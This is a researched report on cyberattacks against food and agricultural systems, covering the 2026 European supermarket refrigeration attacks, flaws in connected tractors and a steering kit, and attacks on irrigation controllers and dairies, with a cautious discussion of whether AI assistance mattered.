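Iran's foreign ministry called the accusation "baseless and biased" and said the French government was "unable even to control refrigerator temperatures". Iran routinely denies carrying out cyberattacks, so the denial is not much evidence either way.

Some press accounts attribute the October supermarket attack to two units of Iran's Guards, Shahid Kaveh and Shahid Shoostari. Poireault reports that the Paris prosecutor linked it to both. Martin's more detailed account of the ANSSI report attributes the attack to Shahid Kaveh, and older operations, such as one against *Charlie Hebdo*, to Shahid Shoostari. Both units belong to the same centre within the Guards, which may be why some accounts conflate them.

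On November 4, two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, posted a video claiming responsibility for attacks on refrigeration in several European countries, including Sweden, according to Sweden Herald's *Pro-Russian hacker groups claim responsibility for attacks on refrigeration systems across Europe* (2026). Sweden was hit only in the second wave. As proof, NoName057(16) said it had published logins and passwords belonging to Danfoss employees and customers (Martinsen, *Russere hævder at stå bag voldsomme hackerangreb i Europa*, 2026).

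Even if those passwords are real, they don't show that anyone used them to heat a freezer in Sweden. The group could have taken them in an earlier break-in or bought them from somebody else. DomainTools Investigations found that the other details in the video were already public when it appeared. It also considers the claim consistent with the groups' history of attacking exposed industrial systems. That is fair, but a group with such a history might also want to take credit for somebody else's attack. A Danish government agency responsible for civil resilience said on November 5 that it was too early to tell whether either group had played a part, according to B.T.'s *Pro-russiske hackere tager skylden for cyberangreb mod kølesystemer* (2026).

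DomainTools Investigations reports that Romania's national cybersecurity director described the second-wave incidents as technically unsophisticated and did not suspect a state. The public evidence for his view concerns how easy the attack was. He told Romanian journalists that the six shops' systems were directly accessible from the internet and ran fairly old software.

That is a good reason to think an amateur could have done it, but it doesn't rule out a government. State hackers don't need a sophisticated method when a crude one will work, and a crude method is harder to trace to a particular group. If the French are right about October, a state unit had done almost exactly the same thing three weeks earlier.

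The three positions can all be partly right. Iranian officers could have attacked France in October, and somebody else, pro-Russian or otherwise, could have copied them in November, after newspapers had explained which equipment was involved and what happened to it. A single group could also have carried out both waves, since both came on a Sunday night, when few people are in the shops, and affected the same sort of equipment. But the resemblance is weak evidence for a single group, because a copycat would have had the same reasons for choosing a Sunday night. In the published accounts, no authority has attributed the November attacks to anyone.

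### Shahid Kaveh's earlier attacks

The French attribution is more believable because American agencies had already linked the same unit to attacks on industrial controllers. Earlier in 2026, the US Defense Department, the FBI, the National Security Agency and others identified Shahid Kaveh as another name for CyberAv3ngers, a group that had presented itself as hacktivists and attacked controllers at American water utilities in 2023. The US State Department has since offered up to $10 million for information on six Revolutionary Guards officials connected with those attacks. French authorities also link the unit to several other supposed hacktivist groups, including Soldiers of Solomon and Mr. Soul.

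US agencies stated in 2025 that the Iranian campaign known for its 2023 attacks on water systems had also targeted food and beverage manufacturing. Those attacks matter to the food industry because the same kind of PLC can run a pump in a waterworks or a tank in a factory.

A brewery in the Pittsburgh area was reportedly among the victims. The agencies' statement makes this plausible, but it describes an industry and doesn't confirm any individual victim. The brewery also doesn't appear in the accounts of the group's record that accompanied the French attribution, so it is best treated as a probable small case. The argument doesn't depend on it, because the 2025 statement is enough to show that the group's targets had included food companies before it was blamed for the French attack.

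In 2023, the group attacked controllers in several places and became known mainly for having done so. In 2026, if the attribution is correct, it attacked equipment at hundreds of businesses in one night, ruining stock and starting fires. The greater damage could reflect better skills or a better choice of target, since six hours at the wrong setting does much more harm to a fridge full of food than to many other machines. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and the second requires no technical progress.

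### Did the attackers need AI?

No authority has publicly reported that AI played a part in either wave. Published accounts of the French investigation mention language, addresses, tools and methods, but no AI model. The Romanian explanation points to exposure and old software. The pro-Russian groups had an incentive to exaggerate their skill, but said only that they had used the controllers' existing functions and no malicious code.

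The lack of any mention of AI is some evidence that it was unimportant, but not very strong evidence. A controller may record that somebody changed a setting, though many older ones do not record even that. It will not record whether the attacker asked an AI model to explain the manual or write a script. To learn this, investigators would need the attackers' computers or an AI company's records. Investigators are interested in the subject, since an August 2026 advisory dealt with AI-written scripts, so they would probably have mentioned clear signs of AI if they had found any and felt free to publish them.

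The better evidence is that the attacks seem to have required little skill. DomainTools Investigations calls the method "trivial" and thinks any person or group who came across the systems could have done it. Two days after the October attack, François Deruty, a former operations director at ANSSI, said the culprit could be anyone from a sophisticated state-sponsored team to a disgruntled French student. He would not have included a student if the attack had obviously required years of training.

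"Trivial" describes only the method. Reaching about 700 sites in one night also takes preparation, and the French government stressed the campaign's scale more than its ingenuity. But people have automated repetitive computer work with ordinary scripts for decades, and a well-funded military unit doesn't need a language model to write one.

Attackers can therefore do serious harm through food-sector controllers without AI. Where equipment is this poorly protected, an AI agent could carry out every stage of an attack and still add little to what the attackers could have done without it. There will probably be a confirmed AI-assisted attack on a food company's refrigeration at some point, and people will naturally credit the AI with all of the damage, even though it may have made little difference.

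One could argue that AI hardly matters here, because the difficulty of the attack was never what stopped people. The CISA advisory had been public since 2025, and the systems were easy to attack. If a student could have done it, the fact that nobody did it on this scale until October 2026 suggests that people lacked a motive. Very few people want to spoil the food in several hundred supermarkets, and there is no money in it.

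The opposing argument is that the attack was trivial only for people who already knew about the equipment. An ordinary person with a grudge has never heard of a refrigeration controller and would not think to read a government advisory on one. Even this low barrier could stop almost everyone who might want to cause trouble. An AI model that can explain unfamiliar equipment in plain language and help with the tedious steps would lower it further. The number of people with both the motive and the means could then grow considerably, even if attacks became no more sophisticated.

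The refrigeration attacks support the first argument slightly more. If France is right about October, the attackers had been interfering with industrial controllers since at least 2023. They presumably could have attacked fridges earlier, but they, or their superiors, had not yet decided to. If copycats were responsible for November, that would support the other side by showing that some people will attack once they know it works. But news coverage would have been enough to tell them that, and there is still no sign that they needed an AI model.

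None of this applies to well-protected equipment. The fridges failed because strangers could access their controls and nobody noticed for hours. The blood service lost nothing because something independent was monitoring the temperature, and a milk pasteuriser has a separate, sealed safety device for much the same reason. An intruder would need to know more about the process to get past protections like these, so help from a capable model could make a larger difference. The attacks of 2026 don't show how much larger, because the attackers had so many easier targets.

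## How secure are connected tractors?

Researchers have found serious flaws in the online services that farm machines rely on, but there is no well-documented public case of a malicious hacker tampering with a tractor while it was working. Unlike the French shops' refrigeration controllers, which were apparently open to anyone on the internet, a tractor mostly communicates through a cloud service that its maker runs. A farmer therefore depends on the maker's security as well as the machine's. A flaw in the cloud service could affect thousands of machines at once, while an attacker would need physical access to a machine to exploit some of the flaws in the machine itself. Accounts of "hacked tractors" often fail to distinguish between these two kinds of flaw.

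### What a tractor connects to

The computers inside a tractor exchange messages over a shared network called a CAN bus, which cars also use. When a farmer hitches up an implement, such as a planter or a baler, it communicates with the tractor through a standard called ISOBUS, which lets one brand's tractor work with another's implement. *EcoTIM* (2026) describes a feature called Tractor Implement Management (TIM), which lets the implement command the tractor. A baler, for example, can stop the tractor when a bale is ready.

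Like many factory protocols, ISOBUS has no encryption or authentication, according to *ISO FastLane* (2026), a proposal for a faster version. Its main protection is restricted access to the connectors. TIM is better protected because the tractor and the implement check each other's digital certificates before one accepts commands from the other, according to *The Cybersecurity and Operational Resiliency Challenges in Agriculture* (2026) by Riashy, a consultant who spent eight years working on farm machinery. Extending such checks to everything is awkward because certificates expire and most farm machines have no reliable clock for checking the date.

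The tractor steers using a satellite receiver on the cab roof, usually with a correction signal that makes the receiver accurate to less than an inch. These receivers are valuable enough that thieves steal them to order. Munro (2025), in *Exploiting AgTech connectivity to corner the grain market*, describes riding in combine harvesters that could do nearly everything in a mapped field except turn round at the end of a row, and some could do that too.

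Telematics is the link through which a vehicle sends data to its maker, dealer or owner and receives data or commands. John Deere (2022) says its version collects data including the machine's location, settings, fault codes, software versions and attached implements. Farmers can see much of this in an online service called the Operations Center. Munro, a security tester, worries more about the harvest data than the steering. Anyone who could see what every combine was cutting would know the size of the grain crop before grain traders did. He presents this as a thought exercise and does not suggest that anyone has done it.

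Dealers also have access, through the special laptops and web portals they use to activate machines, install updates and diagnose faults. One careless dealer could therefore expose many farms, much as one refrigeration contractor can expose many cold stores.

Riashy says farm machines stay in use for 20 to 40 years and many never receive a software update. Fields often have no mobile coverage, and no farmer wants to risk a failed update during harvest week. In *A Q&A on Data Protection with Lane Arthur*, John Deere says it updates its software several times a year and would respond immediately to a significant vulnerability. This is more reassuring for the cloud service, where the company can install the fix itself, than for a fifteen-year-old tractor.

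### The web flaws of 2021

The research that made tractor security a public issue focused on John Deere's website and apps rather than its tractors. In April 2021, an Australian known as Sick Codes reported two flaws, which he had investigated with Kevin Kenney and Willie Cade. According to Vice's *Bugs Allowed Hackers to Dox John Deere Tractor Owners*, one flaw revealed usernames and the other could reveal the name and address of a machine's owner. Deere fixed the first within days and the second the following week. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

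Deere said that neither flaw gave access to customer accounts or "sensitive personal information". Sick Codes called that a lie, and Vice's reporter watched a video that showed addresses next to particular machines. Deere's statement might be defensible if the company doesn't count a home address as sensitive, but a farmer who keeps a million-dollar harvester at that address might disagree. The first reports overstated the problem. Vice corrected its claim that the flaws exposed all Deere owners, since the database held little or nothing on older machines.

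That August, Sick Codes presented a larger set of findings at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Vice reported that his group had obtained credentials for Deere's internal systems. He said an attacker could have used them to log in as any user and upload or delete data. The group also found an exposed server at Case IH, a rival brand, that revealed user details and might have let someone take over users' accounts. Sick Codes said the group could "do whatever the heck we wanted" with the Operations Center, and that they stopped at about that point.

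He also said an attacker might, for example, ruin a field with too much chemical or send a tractor onto a highway. Deere replied that none of the flaws had allowed access to customer accounts and that none "would have affected machines in use".

The group demonstrated access to web services. It was an inference that this access would have let them drive a tractor or change a sprayer's dose, and nobody tested it in public because the group stopped there, as responsible researchers should. *Farm equipment security at DEF CON 29* (Root, 2021) points out that Sick Codes drew no direct link between the flaws he found and the disasters he described. He argued that companies with such basic mistakes on their websites probably protected their machines no better. Yet the same article says near the top that the flaws gave direct control over the machines, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that Sick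 Codes had in effect controlled some of them.

His inference is reasonable as a suspicion, since a company that leaves simple holes in one system often leaves them in others. But the team that builds a sign-on page usually doesn't build the steering controller, which may have protections the page lacks. Deere's denial isn't conclusive either, since the company had reason to minimise the problem and its April statement had been, at best, carefully worded.

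Both makers fixed the flaws. Deere was slow to respond at first, and Sick Codes brought in CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to help.

### The display takeover of 2022

A year later, Sick Codes returned to DEF CON with work on actual farm equipment. He had taken full control of two models of the touchscreen display that drivers use to operate Deere tractors. This was a "jailbreak", meaning he bypassed the maker's limits on what an owner can do with a device. According to *6 Things Dealers Need to Know*, a trade article for equipment dealers, the attack did not work remotely. It required changes to the display's circuit boards and took months of trial and error to develop.

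A saboteur seems to have little reason to use the John Deere jailbreak, because it involves taking the tractor's display apart, and anyone who can do that has quicker ways to ruin the tractor. Owners had the most to gain, because the jailbreak got past the check that reserves some functions for dealers. However, Popular Science's *John Deere tractors are getting the jailbreak treatment from hackers* notes that an attacker might combine this kind of flaw with others.

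Someone who opens up one device may find a flaw or a password that works on every other device of the same type, so research on a single machine can affect thousands. Sick Codes thought that someone could turn his discoveries into a tool that made the jailbreak much easier. Secrecy and complicated hardware had delayed him by months, but they would delay the next person much less. AI may also shorten this kind of investigation for both owners and attackers.

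### An add-on steering kit

The best evidence that attackers could use a flaw to reach tractors remotely comes from the AT2, an add-on kit from the Chinese company FJDynamics that makes an ordinary tractor steer itself. Felix Eberstaller and Bernhard Rader of the security firm Limes Security presented their research on it at the Black Hat conference in August 2025. In *Talks & Presentations*, f0rw4rd, one of the project's lead researchers, cites press coverage that put the number of affected tractors at more than 46,000. According to ThreatBeat's *Hackers make hay?*, a summary of that coverage, the researchers could spy on tens of thousands of tractors at once and take full control of any of them.

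The maker published its own account, which supports much of what the researchers reported. FJDynamics' *External Penetration Testing Vulnerability Remediation Report* (2025) lists 11 vulnerabilities and rates three of them as severe. One of the three let outsiders read the positions of other customers' tractors and send commands to all the connected devices. Another vulnerability, rated one category lower, could have let an attacker close to a tractor take over the kit and interfere with the tractor's steering. The company doesn't say whether an attacker could also have steered a tractor remotely.

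Even the narrower finding is more serious than anything Deere conceded in 2021, because it concerned equipment that steers heavy machines and it covered the whole fleet.

FJDynamics dates its fixes to late July 2025, about a week before the conference, but the press had already covered the flaws in June. Publicity may have hurried the company, but it also meant attackers knew something was wrong several weeks before the fixes. The fix to the cloud service protected every customer at once. Other fixes required an update to each kit, with help from the company's field engineers. The report gives deadlines for these updates but not the number of farmers who installed them. A farmer who had sold the tractor or parked it until spring could easily have missed the update.

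The case also makes it harder to judge a tractor's security by its brand, because a machine may leave the factory with well-protected steering and then get an add-on from a company with weaker security.

### False positions and wrong doses

Attackers can disrupt a tractor's satellite steering even if its software is sound. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones that make the receiver calculate the wrong position. Riashy lists both among the main threats to precision farming, where an error of a few inches can put a planter on the wrong row.

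Most work on defences concerns other vehicles. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) reviews methods that compare the satellite position with other data, such as motion sensor readings, the distance the wheels have turned, or laser scans of the surroundings. If the sources disagree, the satellite position may be wrong. One earlier method reportedly detected even slow drifts of a few centimetres in under a minute. Tractors could use similar checks, although a bare field has fewer landmarks for laser scans than a street.

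Spoofing is also hard to do on a large scale because the false signal has to come from within radio range of the tractor, so it threatens one field or district at a time. Riashy reports that encrypted and authenticated correction signals are coming into use, but older receivers and base stations remain exposed.

Academic research on the security of field machinery is growing from a small base. In 2022, Freyhof, Pitla and Grispos wrote in *Towards a Cybersecurity Testbed for Agricultural Vehicles and Environments* that little research had looked for flaws in real farm equipment, and described a test bench for doing so. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) finds that publications have multiplied since 2020 and that most concern field equipment such as drones and GPS-guided tractors. Two systematic reviews from 2024 covered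 58 documents and 37 articles. But much of the public evidence of actual flaws still comes from hackers at conferences.

The most concrete academic estimate of the losses assumes that an attack has already succeeded. In *Investigating The Implications of Cyberattacks Against Precision Agricultural Equipment*, Freyhof, Grispos and colleagues (2025) modelled a 100-acre maize field in Nebraska on which an attacker had altered the fertiliser doses. They calculated the yield from each altered dose by reversing the state's standard formula for how much nitrogen maize needs. Without an attack, the field made a profit of about $112,000 after the cost of fertiliser. The three attack scenarios cut that profit by about $13,000, $14,500 and $32,000, or between 12% and 29%.

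These losses would hurt a farmer without destroying the farm, at least if only one field suffered. They would also be smaller if maize sold for less than the assumed $7.53 a bushel. A bigger weakness is the evidence that someone could take over the tractor in the first place, for which Freyhof and colleagues cite research on hacking cars. The analogy is fair, since cars and tractors both use CAN buses, but that research did not test an attack on a fertiliser applicator.

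### Has anyone attacked a working tractor?

Lists of farm cyberattacks tend to contain attacks on companies. The Vermont Agency of Agriculture, in *Cyber Threats to Agriculture*, introduces the dangers to farm machinery with a May 2022 ransomware attack on the tractor maker AGCO, but that was an attack on the manufacturer, not on its tractors.

Riashy's list of notable incidents has five entries: ransomware at JBS, NEW Cooperative and the British retailer Marks & Spencer, the research on Deere, and the disabling of stolen machines in Ukraine. None is a malicious attack on a tractor in a field. The Deere entry groups flaws in firmware and web services together as allowing remote access, and does not distinguish the web flaws of 2021 from those in the display that Sick Codes had to take apart. Elsewhere, Riashy writes that false satellite signals are among the risks "already present in the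 field", but the list includes no such case.

The lack of recorded attacks is good evidence against dramatic attacks but rather poor evidence against subtle ones. If a hacked tractor had driven onto a motorway, somebody would have noticed and newspapers would have reported it. A slightly wrong dose of fertiliser would be much easier to miss, because a poor yield has many ordinary explanations. Freyhof and colleagues add that the usual methods for investigating a computer break-in may not work on farm machines, which might lose the evidence when switched off.

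Farmers may also cope with some failures better than the conference talks suggest. Sick Codes told TechNadu that agriculture is "quite good at dealing with downtime", citing an outage at Deere's Operations Center. But at DEF CON, he warned that a self-steering tractor might keep driving after losing its connection and hit somebody. Both could be true, since losing access to online records for an afternoon is far less dangerous than losing control of a moving machine.

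### The harvesters stolen from Ukraine

The best-known case of farm machinery being disabled remotely involved stolen equipment and was not an attack in the usual sense. In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine. Some went more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found they couldn't start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely, according to a CNN report published by CTV News as *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*.

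The account of the lock comes from one local contact, whom CNN did not name for the person's safety. Many outlets repeated this contact's account, as DW made clear in its version. Later accounts differ on who applied the lock. The Washington Times (2022) credits the dealership, while Riashy refers to software controlled by the manufacturer.

This difference matters for security because an attacker might need only one dealer's login if dealers can lock a harvester, but would have to break into a large company that presumably guards the function closely if only the maker can. If the story is right, stopping a machine remotely is an ordinary feature, so an intruder with stolen access would not have to develop a way to do it. A gang that locked harvesters during harvest week could demand a large ransom.

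However, the case supports only that conclusion. The machines were idle, and locking an engine before it starts is much simpler than steering a tractor or changing the dose it applies while it works. The lock may not have been permanent either, because the same contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass it.

The lock worked for the dealership because it kept an army from using its stolen machines, but it also shows farmers that someone else can switch off theirs.

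### Who may repair a tractor?

Farmers were arguing with manufacturers about that power well before the invasion. A modern tractor may not start because of a faulty sensor reading, and clearing the fault can require software that only dealers have. Kyle Wiens, a right-to-repair campaigner, told Tech Brew that Deere's technicians carried diagnostic software that the company would not give to farmers (*John Deere's digital embrace puts a spotlight on its cybersecurity practices*, 2022). Customers could buy a limited version, starting at $1,200.

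Manufacturers say such limits protect safety, cybersecurity and intellectual property. The safety argument has some force, because a badly modified brake or steering controller could kill a driver or a bystander. A repair tool that can rewrite a tractor's software would also be useful to a saboteur, and the more copies exist, the more likely one is to be lost or stolen.

Repair advocates reply that secrecy mainly hides flaws from the people who would report them. *Security researcher take-down of John Deere*, a repair forum discussion, makes this case using the 2021 findings and the slogan "no security through obscurity". Riashy, who is not a campaigner, adds the more practical objection that farmers who cannot get official tools may turn to unofficial ones that bypass the security controls. A tractor running unknown software during harvest would then be less secure than one its owner could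 repair properly.

The published research mostly supports the right-to-repair advocates. The 2021 flaws were in Deere's web services, and the most serious flaws in the steering kit were in the systems that served all its customers. Keeping farmers away from diagnostic software would have prevented none of them. The 2022 jailbreak is a stronger example for the manufacturers, because it broke a lock that did restrict access. But Sick Codes needed physical access to the machine to do it, and he argued that farmers should be able to repair their own equipment.

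The main question is whether a company can share repair functions without giving access to everything else. It could probably give an independent mechanic a tool that works only on one customer's tractor, records what it does, and stops working if the tool is reported stolen. Dealers' tools need the same safeguards, since thieves can steal a dealership's laptop too.

On July 8, 2026, Deere settled with the Federal Trade Commission and five states, which had sued it in January 2025 over its control of repairs. Deere had denied the allegations. The settlement requires it to make diagnostic and repair tools available to owners and independent shops, with compliance oversight for ten years, according to Raza (2026), in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*. The order still needed a judge's approval when Raza reported it. In April, Deere had agreed to pay farmers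 $99 million in a separate class action.

### How manufacturers treat researchers

In 2021, Deere's process for receiving reports of security flaws was itself a problem. The company invited Sick Codes to a private programme that paid for such reports, but he withdrew because he would have had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and give up his freedom to publish.

John Deere has since spent more on outside help, and says in *Hacker Heroes* (2025) that it has paid over $1.5 million since 2022 to people who report flaws through its bug bounty program. The company counts 84 current participants and more than 2,500 submissions. One participant, who goes by Archangel, says the program covers Deere's entire range of products. The payments suggest that the researchers found real problems, but the total doesn't show how many were in tractors or how serious they were.

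Researchers outside the bug bounty face stricter rules. John Deere's undated *Responsible Disclosure Policy* offers the public no reward, excludes "machines or equipment" from its scope, and bars researchers from publishing a flaw without the company's approval. It also states that Deere has no bug bounty. Either the policy is older than the bounty or the bounty is by invitation, which would fit Deere's description of its participants as selected. Under the policy, an uninvited researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a tractor is not covered by the company's promise not to sue.

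There are decent reasons to keep amateurs from experimenting on twenty-tonne machines. Coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the maker first and publishes after the fix, also requires the researcher to wait. But if the maker can veto publication permanently, customers have to trust that the company fixed the flaw, and other manufacturers can't learn from it. European law will soon require makers to handle such reports, which may limit their discretion.

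The industry is more open about training. Amelia Wietting, a security engineer at Deere, led the 2022 launch of the CyberTractor Challenge, where university students spend a week learning to hack farm machines. In 2024 she helped turn it into a non-profit organisation and invited other manufacturers, according to IPM Newsroom's *College students hacked into tractors. Manufacturers wanted them to do it*. John Deere reported that its rivals CNH and AGCO took part that year. Karl Heimer, who worked with Deere on the event, had feared that any company that started such an event would keep the lessons to itself, but says he was wrong.

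About two dozen students came to Iowa State University in 2025 to test real tractors. That is a small class for an industry whose machines stay in use for decades, but few people outside the manufacturers get this chance. Some participants have gone on to work for manufacturers, including Trent Walraven, who joined Deere's IT development programme.

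## How secure are irrigation controllers and automated barns?

Attackers have interfered with irrigation controllers and milking systems on working farms, but nobody has clearly documented a similar attack on tractors. In April 2023, intruders disabled irrigation controllers on several Israeli farms. That December, intruders reportedly shut down the milking robots at two California dairies. The known damage is small, but crops and animals rely on this equipment, which often runs unattended. The harm therefore depends heavily on how soon a person notices the fault and whether that person can take over.

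### What an irrigation controller decides

The simplest irrigation controller is a timer that opens valves on a schedule. A "smart" one also checks whether the crop needs water. *Cyberscurity Threats and Defense Mechanisms in IoT network* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which soil sensors send moisture readings by radio to an online service. The service combines the readings with the crop type and the weather forecast, and opens the valves if the soil is dry and no rain is due. It closes them once the soil is moist enough.

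An attacker could cause a wrong watering decision by changing the schedule, the moisture reading or the weather forecast. If a false reading makes the soil seem wet, a working controller will skip the watering, and a farmer who checks the app will see a sensible reason. The first sign of trouble may be wilting plants, which can take days to appear. Overwatering can be even harder to spot, because irrigation often runs at night and the field looks much the same in the morning.

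Soil gives the farmer this time because it stores water. Some indoor farms don't use soil. In aeroponics, for example, roots hang in the air and a machine sprays them with mist. Andrii Vakhnovskyi, of the company IOGRU, estimates in *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* that an aeroponic crop starts to fail within minutes of losing its water, while wrong humidity settings would take 48 to 72 hours to cause a disease outbreak. These figures come from a model of possible attacks, not from an actual attack.

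### Barns leave less time

A modern poultry house is a sealed building, typically about 150 metres long and 16 metres wide. *Estimating action plans for smart poultry houses* (2020) describes one common design, in which automatic curtains let air in on one side and fans on the other side pull it out, along with heat and waste gases. Humidifiers cool the air and furnaces warm it. The controller has to coordinate all of this, because running the fans at full speed in winter can be as harmful as stopping them in summer.

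On a hot day, birds in a full poultry house can start dying within hours of the fans stopping. Dalhousie University's *Hackers, barns, and breakfast* (2026) describes a hypothetical winter case in which an attack on a ventilation controller during a storm endangers thousands of birds.

Cows can wait longer for milking, but not much longer if they are already ill. An expert quoted in the farming magazine Ag Proud says a cow with serious mastitis could die within 48 hours if nobody milks her. Feeding errors usually take longer to do harm. A slightly wrong ration may show up only as slower growth or less milk, which is as easy to miss as a slightly wrong dose of fertiliser.

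### What researchers have tested

*Piping Botnet* (Nassi, Sror and colleagues, 2018), from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, is the best-known study of irrigation controllers. It examined three commercial models of a kind that households and city parks use. Tests on the real devices showed that malicious software on a computer or phone could detect a controller on the same local network within 15 minutes and start the watering. An attacker would first have to infect that computer or phone.

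The more alarming part of the paper is arithmetic. The researchers took an average sprinkler's flow as 2.795 cubic metres an hour and multiplied it by the number of sprinklers and the hours they ran. On this basis, 1,355 sprinklers could empty a standard water tower of 3,785 cubic metres in an hour, and 23,866 could empty a small floodwater reservoir of 400,000 cubic metres in six hours. (The paper puts the second total at 404,244 cubic metres, but its own numbers multiply to about 400,200.)

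The figures come from a calculation that nobody has tested on a real water tower. It assumes that every sprinkler draws from the same tower, that the pressure holds up with all of them running, and that nobody refills the tower in the meantime. Nassi and colleagues outlined a better method that accounts for the capacity of the pipes, but they did not use it for these figures. They also assumed one sprinkler per controller, though most controllers can run several. The true number could therefore be higher or lower. The calculation also concerns a town's water supply, whereas many farms pump their own water from wells or rivers.

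The researchers reported their findings to all three makers in June 2018, and all three confirmed them. One, GreenIQ, decided to encrypt the connection between its controllers and its cloud service and to close a route for remote access. The study is eight years old, so it is better evidence of how carelessly some companies designed early smart controllers than of how secure today's products are.

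The controllers in the 2018 study received sensor readings by wire, so an attacker needed access to the cable to fake a reading. Nassi and colleagues expected wireless sensors to remove that obstacle. Their prediction has held up for a different device, the wireless collars that some dairy farms use to monitor their cows' health. In *The Internet of Insecure Cows*, Barnes-Thornton, Gardiner and Rashid (2023) got the farm system to accept false data as if it came from a real collar. An attacker could presumably use this to hide a sick cow or waste a vet's time on a healthy one, although the farmer could still check the cow in person.

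Much of the newer research consists of literature reviews or software tests. Neethirajan (2025), in *Safeguarding digital livestock farming*, reviews published work on dairy and poultry farms and warns, for example, that false readings of milk's electrical conductivity could hide mastitis. The review is a useful list of what could go wrong, but Neethirajan did not test any devices. *A Trust-Boundary Reference Architecture for Secure Cyber-Physical Agriculture* proposes a safer design for smart irrigation and tests it in software.

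Software that looks for attacks on farm networks is also limited by the data used to train and test it. *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (2026) examines one such dataset. Only 1,229 of its records cover attacks in which an intruder alters data on its way from the sensor, the kind most relevant to fake moisture readings. A detector may therefore be good at spotting conspicuous attacks but miss the one most likely to dry out a field unnoticed.

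### The Israeli controllers

On April 9, 2023, the screens of some irrigation controllers in northern Israel showed the message "You have been hacked, Down with Israel". The government said the attack disrupted irrigation control for about ten farmers. Ofer Barnea, who runs the Upper Galilee Agriculture Company, counted seven disabled controllers, according to JNS's *Cyber attack shutters Galilee farm water controllers* (2023). The counts may cover different areas, since SecurityWeek's *Irrigation Systems in Israel Disrupted by Hacker Attacks on ICS* refers to farms in the Jordan Valley.

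Two days earlier, the farmers had received a warning that advised them to disconnect their controllers from remote communication. Barnea said the disabled controllers apparently belonged to people who hadn't disconnected them. The government told farmers to water by hand and said that irrigation was continuing as normal, and no crop losses were reported.

An official statement, a local manager and a photograph support the basic facts, which makes this one of the better-documented attacks on farm equipment. It is less certain who carried it out. Sophos, a security company, says the message looked like the one in a later attack on a waterworks in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, which suggests that CyberAv3ngers was behind both. But Sophos had too little information about the attackers' methods to be sure. If CyberAv3ngers was responsible, the Iranian unit that France blames for its ruined frozen food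 had attacked farm equipment three years earlier.

The attack did little harm partly because the attackers made it obvious. A farmer who sees a political slogan on the controller knows at once to go and open the valves. An attacker who halved the watering times without changing the screen might have done more damage.

In a similar incident in 2020, attackers had targeted agricultural water pumps in Israel's Upper Galilee. The Water Authority said that local people repaired the equipment immediately and that the attack "had no real effect", according to a news report reposted by York University (2020). The authority had some reason to play the incident down, but a serious water shortage on farms would have been hard to hide.

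Canadian authorities said in 2025 that somebody had remotely changed the temperature and humidity settings of a grain-drying silo that was accessible from the internet, according to Daigle and Odd's article for Carleton University. The article does not record what happened to the grain.

### The Swiss cow

In the best-known cyberattack on a barn, criminals encrypted the data on a dairy farmer's computer and demanded 10,000 francs to release it, but they did not tamper with his milking robot. The farmer, Vital Bircher from the Swiss canton of Zug, got a text message in November 2023 saying that the robot had lost its connection to the computer. The robot still recognised the cows and went on milking them, Bircher says in *Nur das Nötigste auf Stall-PC* (Bühlmann and Haldimann, 2024), an article in a Swiss farming newspaper.

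Bircher refused to pay. He recovered older records for his herd of more than 70 cows but lost recent ones, including insemination dates. Without those dates, he was late to realise that a pregnant cow was in trouble. The calf died in the womb, and the cow could not be saved. NC State Extension's *Milk Cow dies in Data Hostage Case* (2026) reports that he estimated the total cost at about 6,000 francs, including vet's bills and a new computer.

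Some reports said that hackers had taken control of the robot, but NC State Extension says they had not. The story rests largely on the farmer's account, which there is little reason to doubt, since he gained nothing by admitting that he had no recent backup. It is less certain that the attack killed the cow. The missing date probably made a bad outcome more likely, but pregnancies also go wrong on farms with complete records.

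The case is hard to classify as either IT or OT. The criminals used an ordinary method to attack an ordinary computer, but an animal still died because Bircher relied on that computer to know when she was due to give birth. Protecting only the robot would not have helped the animal. A recent backup on a disconnected drive probably would have, and Bircher now makes one every week.

Manufacturers called the attack a one-off. An insurer told Bühlmann and Haldimann that 101 farms had bought its cyber insurance in the two years it had been available, and that none had made a claim. This is only slightly reassuring, because even if all 101 had been insured for the full two years and one farm in a hundred suffered an attack each year, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance of no claims.

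Most cybercrime against farms is more mundane than an attack on their control systems. Doug Jacobson, who runs a cybersecurity centre at Iowa State University, says in *Hackers Are Targeting US Farms and Food Companies* that much of it consists of persuading a farmer to send money to the wrong bank account.

### The Californian dairies

The most serious reported tampering in a barn involved two dairies with milking robots in California's Central Valley. In December 2023, a producer reported that intruders had hacked the dairies, shut down the robots, stopped the cooling and stirring of the milk tanks, released cleaning chemicals into the waste system, and turned on fans and misters in winter. NC State Extension's *A Bad Password (Maybe) Spoils the Milk* (2026) relays this from a February 2024 notice by the California Dairy Quality Assurance Program, an industry body.

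If the account is accurate, the attackers deliberately disrupted most of the physical work of a dairy. Warm milk spoils, unmilked cows are soon in pain, and wet cows in a winter draught can get dangerously cold. NC State Extension gives no figure for lost milk or sick animals and does not say how long the disruption lasted. An investigation pointed to an outside attacker, but the investigators did not establish how the intruders got in. They may have used a default password that nobody had changed.

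None of these accounts mentions AI, and the attackers may have needed little help, as with the French refrigerators. The Israeli controllers were open to remote connections, and the Californian intruders may simply have used the password in the manual.

### Can people still take over?

These incidents suggest that taking over by hand has been easier than noticing the problem. The Israeli farmers could water their crops manually, and they knew to do so because the attackers told them. Bircher received both a message from his system when the connection failed and a ransom demand. In the French shops, where the attackers announced nothing, equipment overheated for about six hours. There are too few incidents to show how often manual valves, alarms or a daily walk through the barn prevent damage.

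An alarm helps only if the intruder can't switch it off. The National Milk Producers Federation (NMPF), which represents American dairy farmers, describes attacks on other equipment in which hackers changed machine settings, disabled the alarms and changed passwords to lock out the operators. A cheap thermometer with its own battery and phone connection would give a farm the kind of independent monitoring that protected the French blood service.

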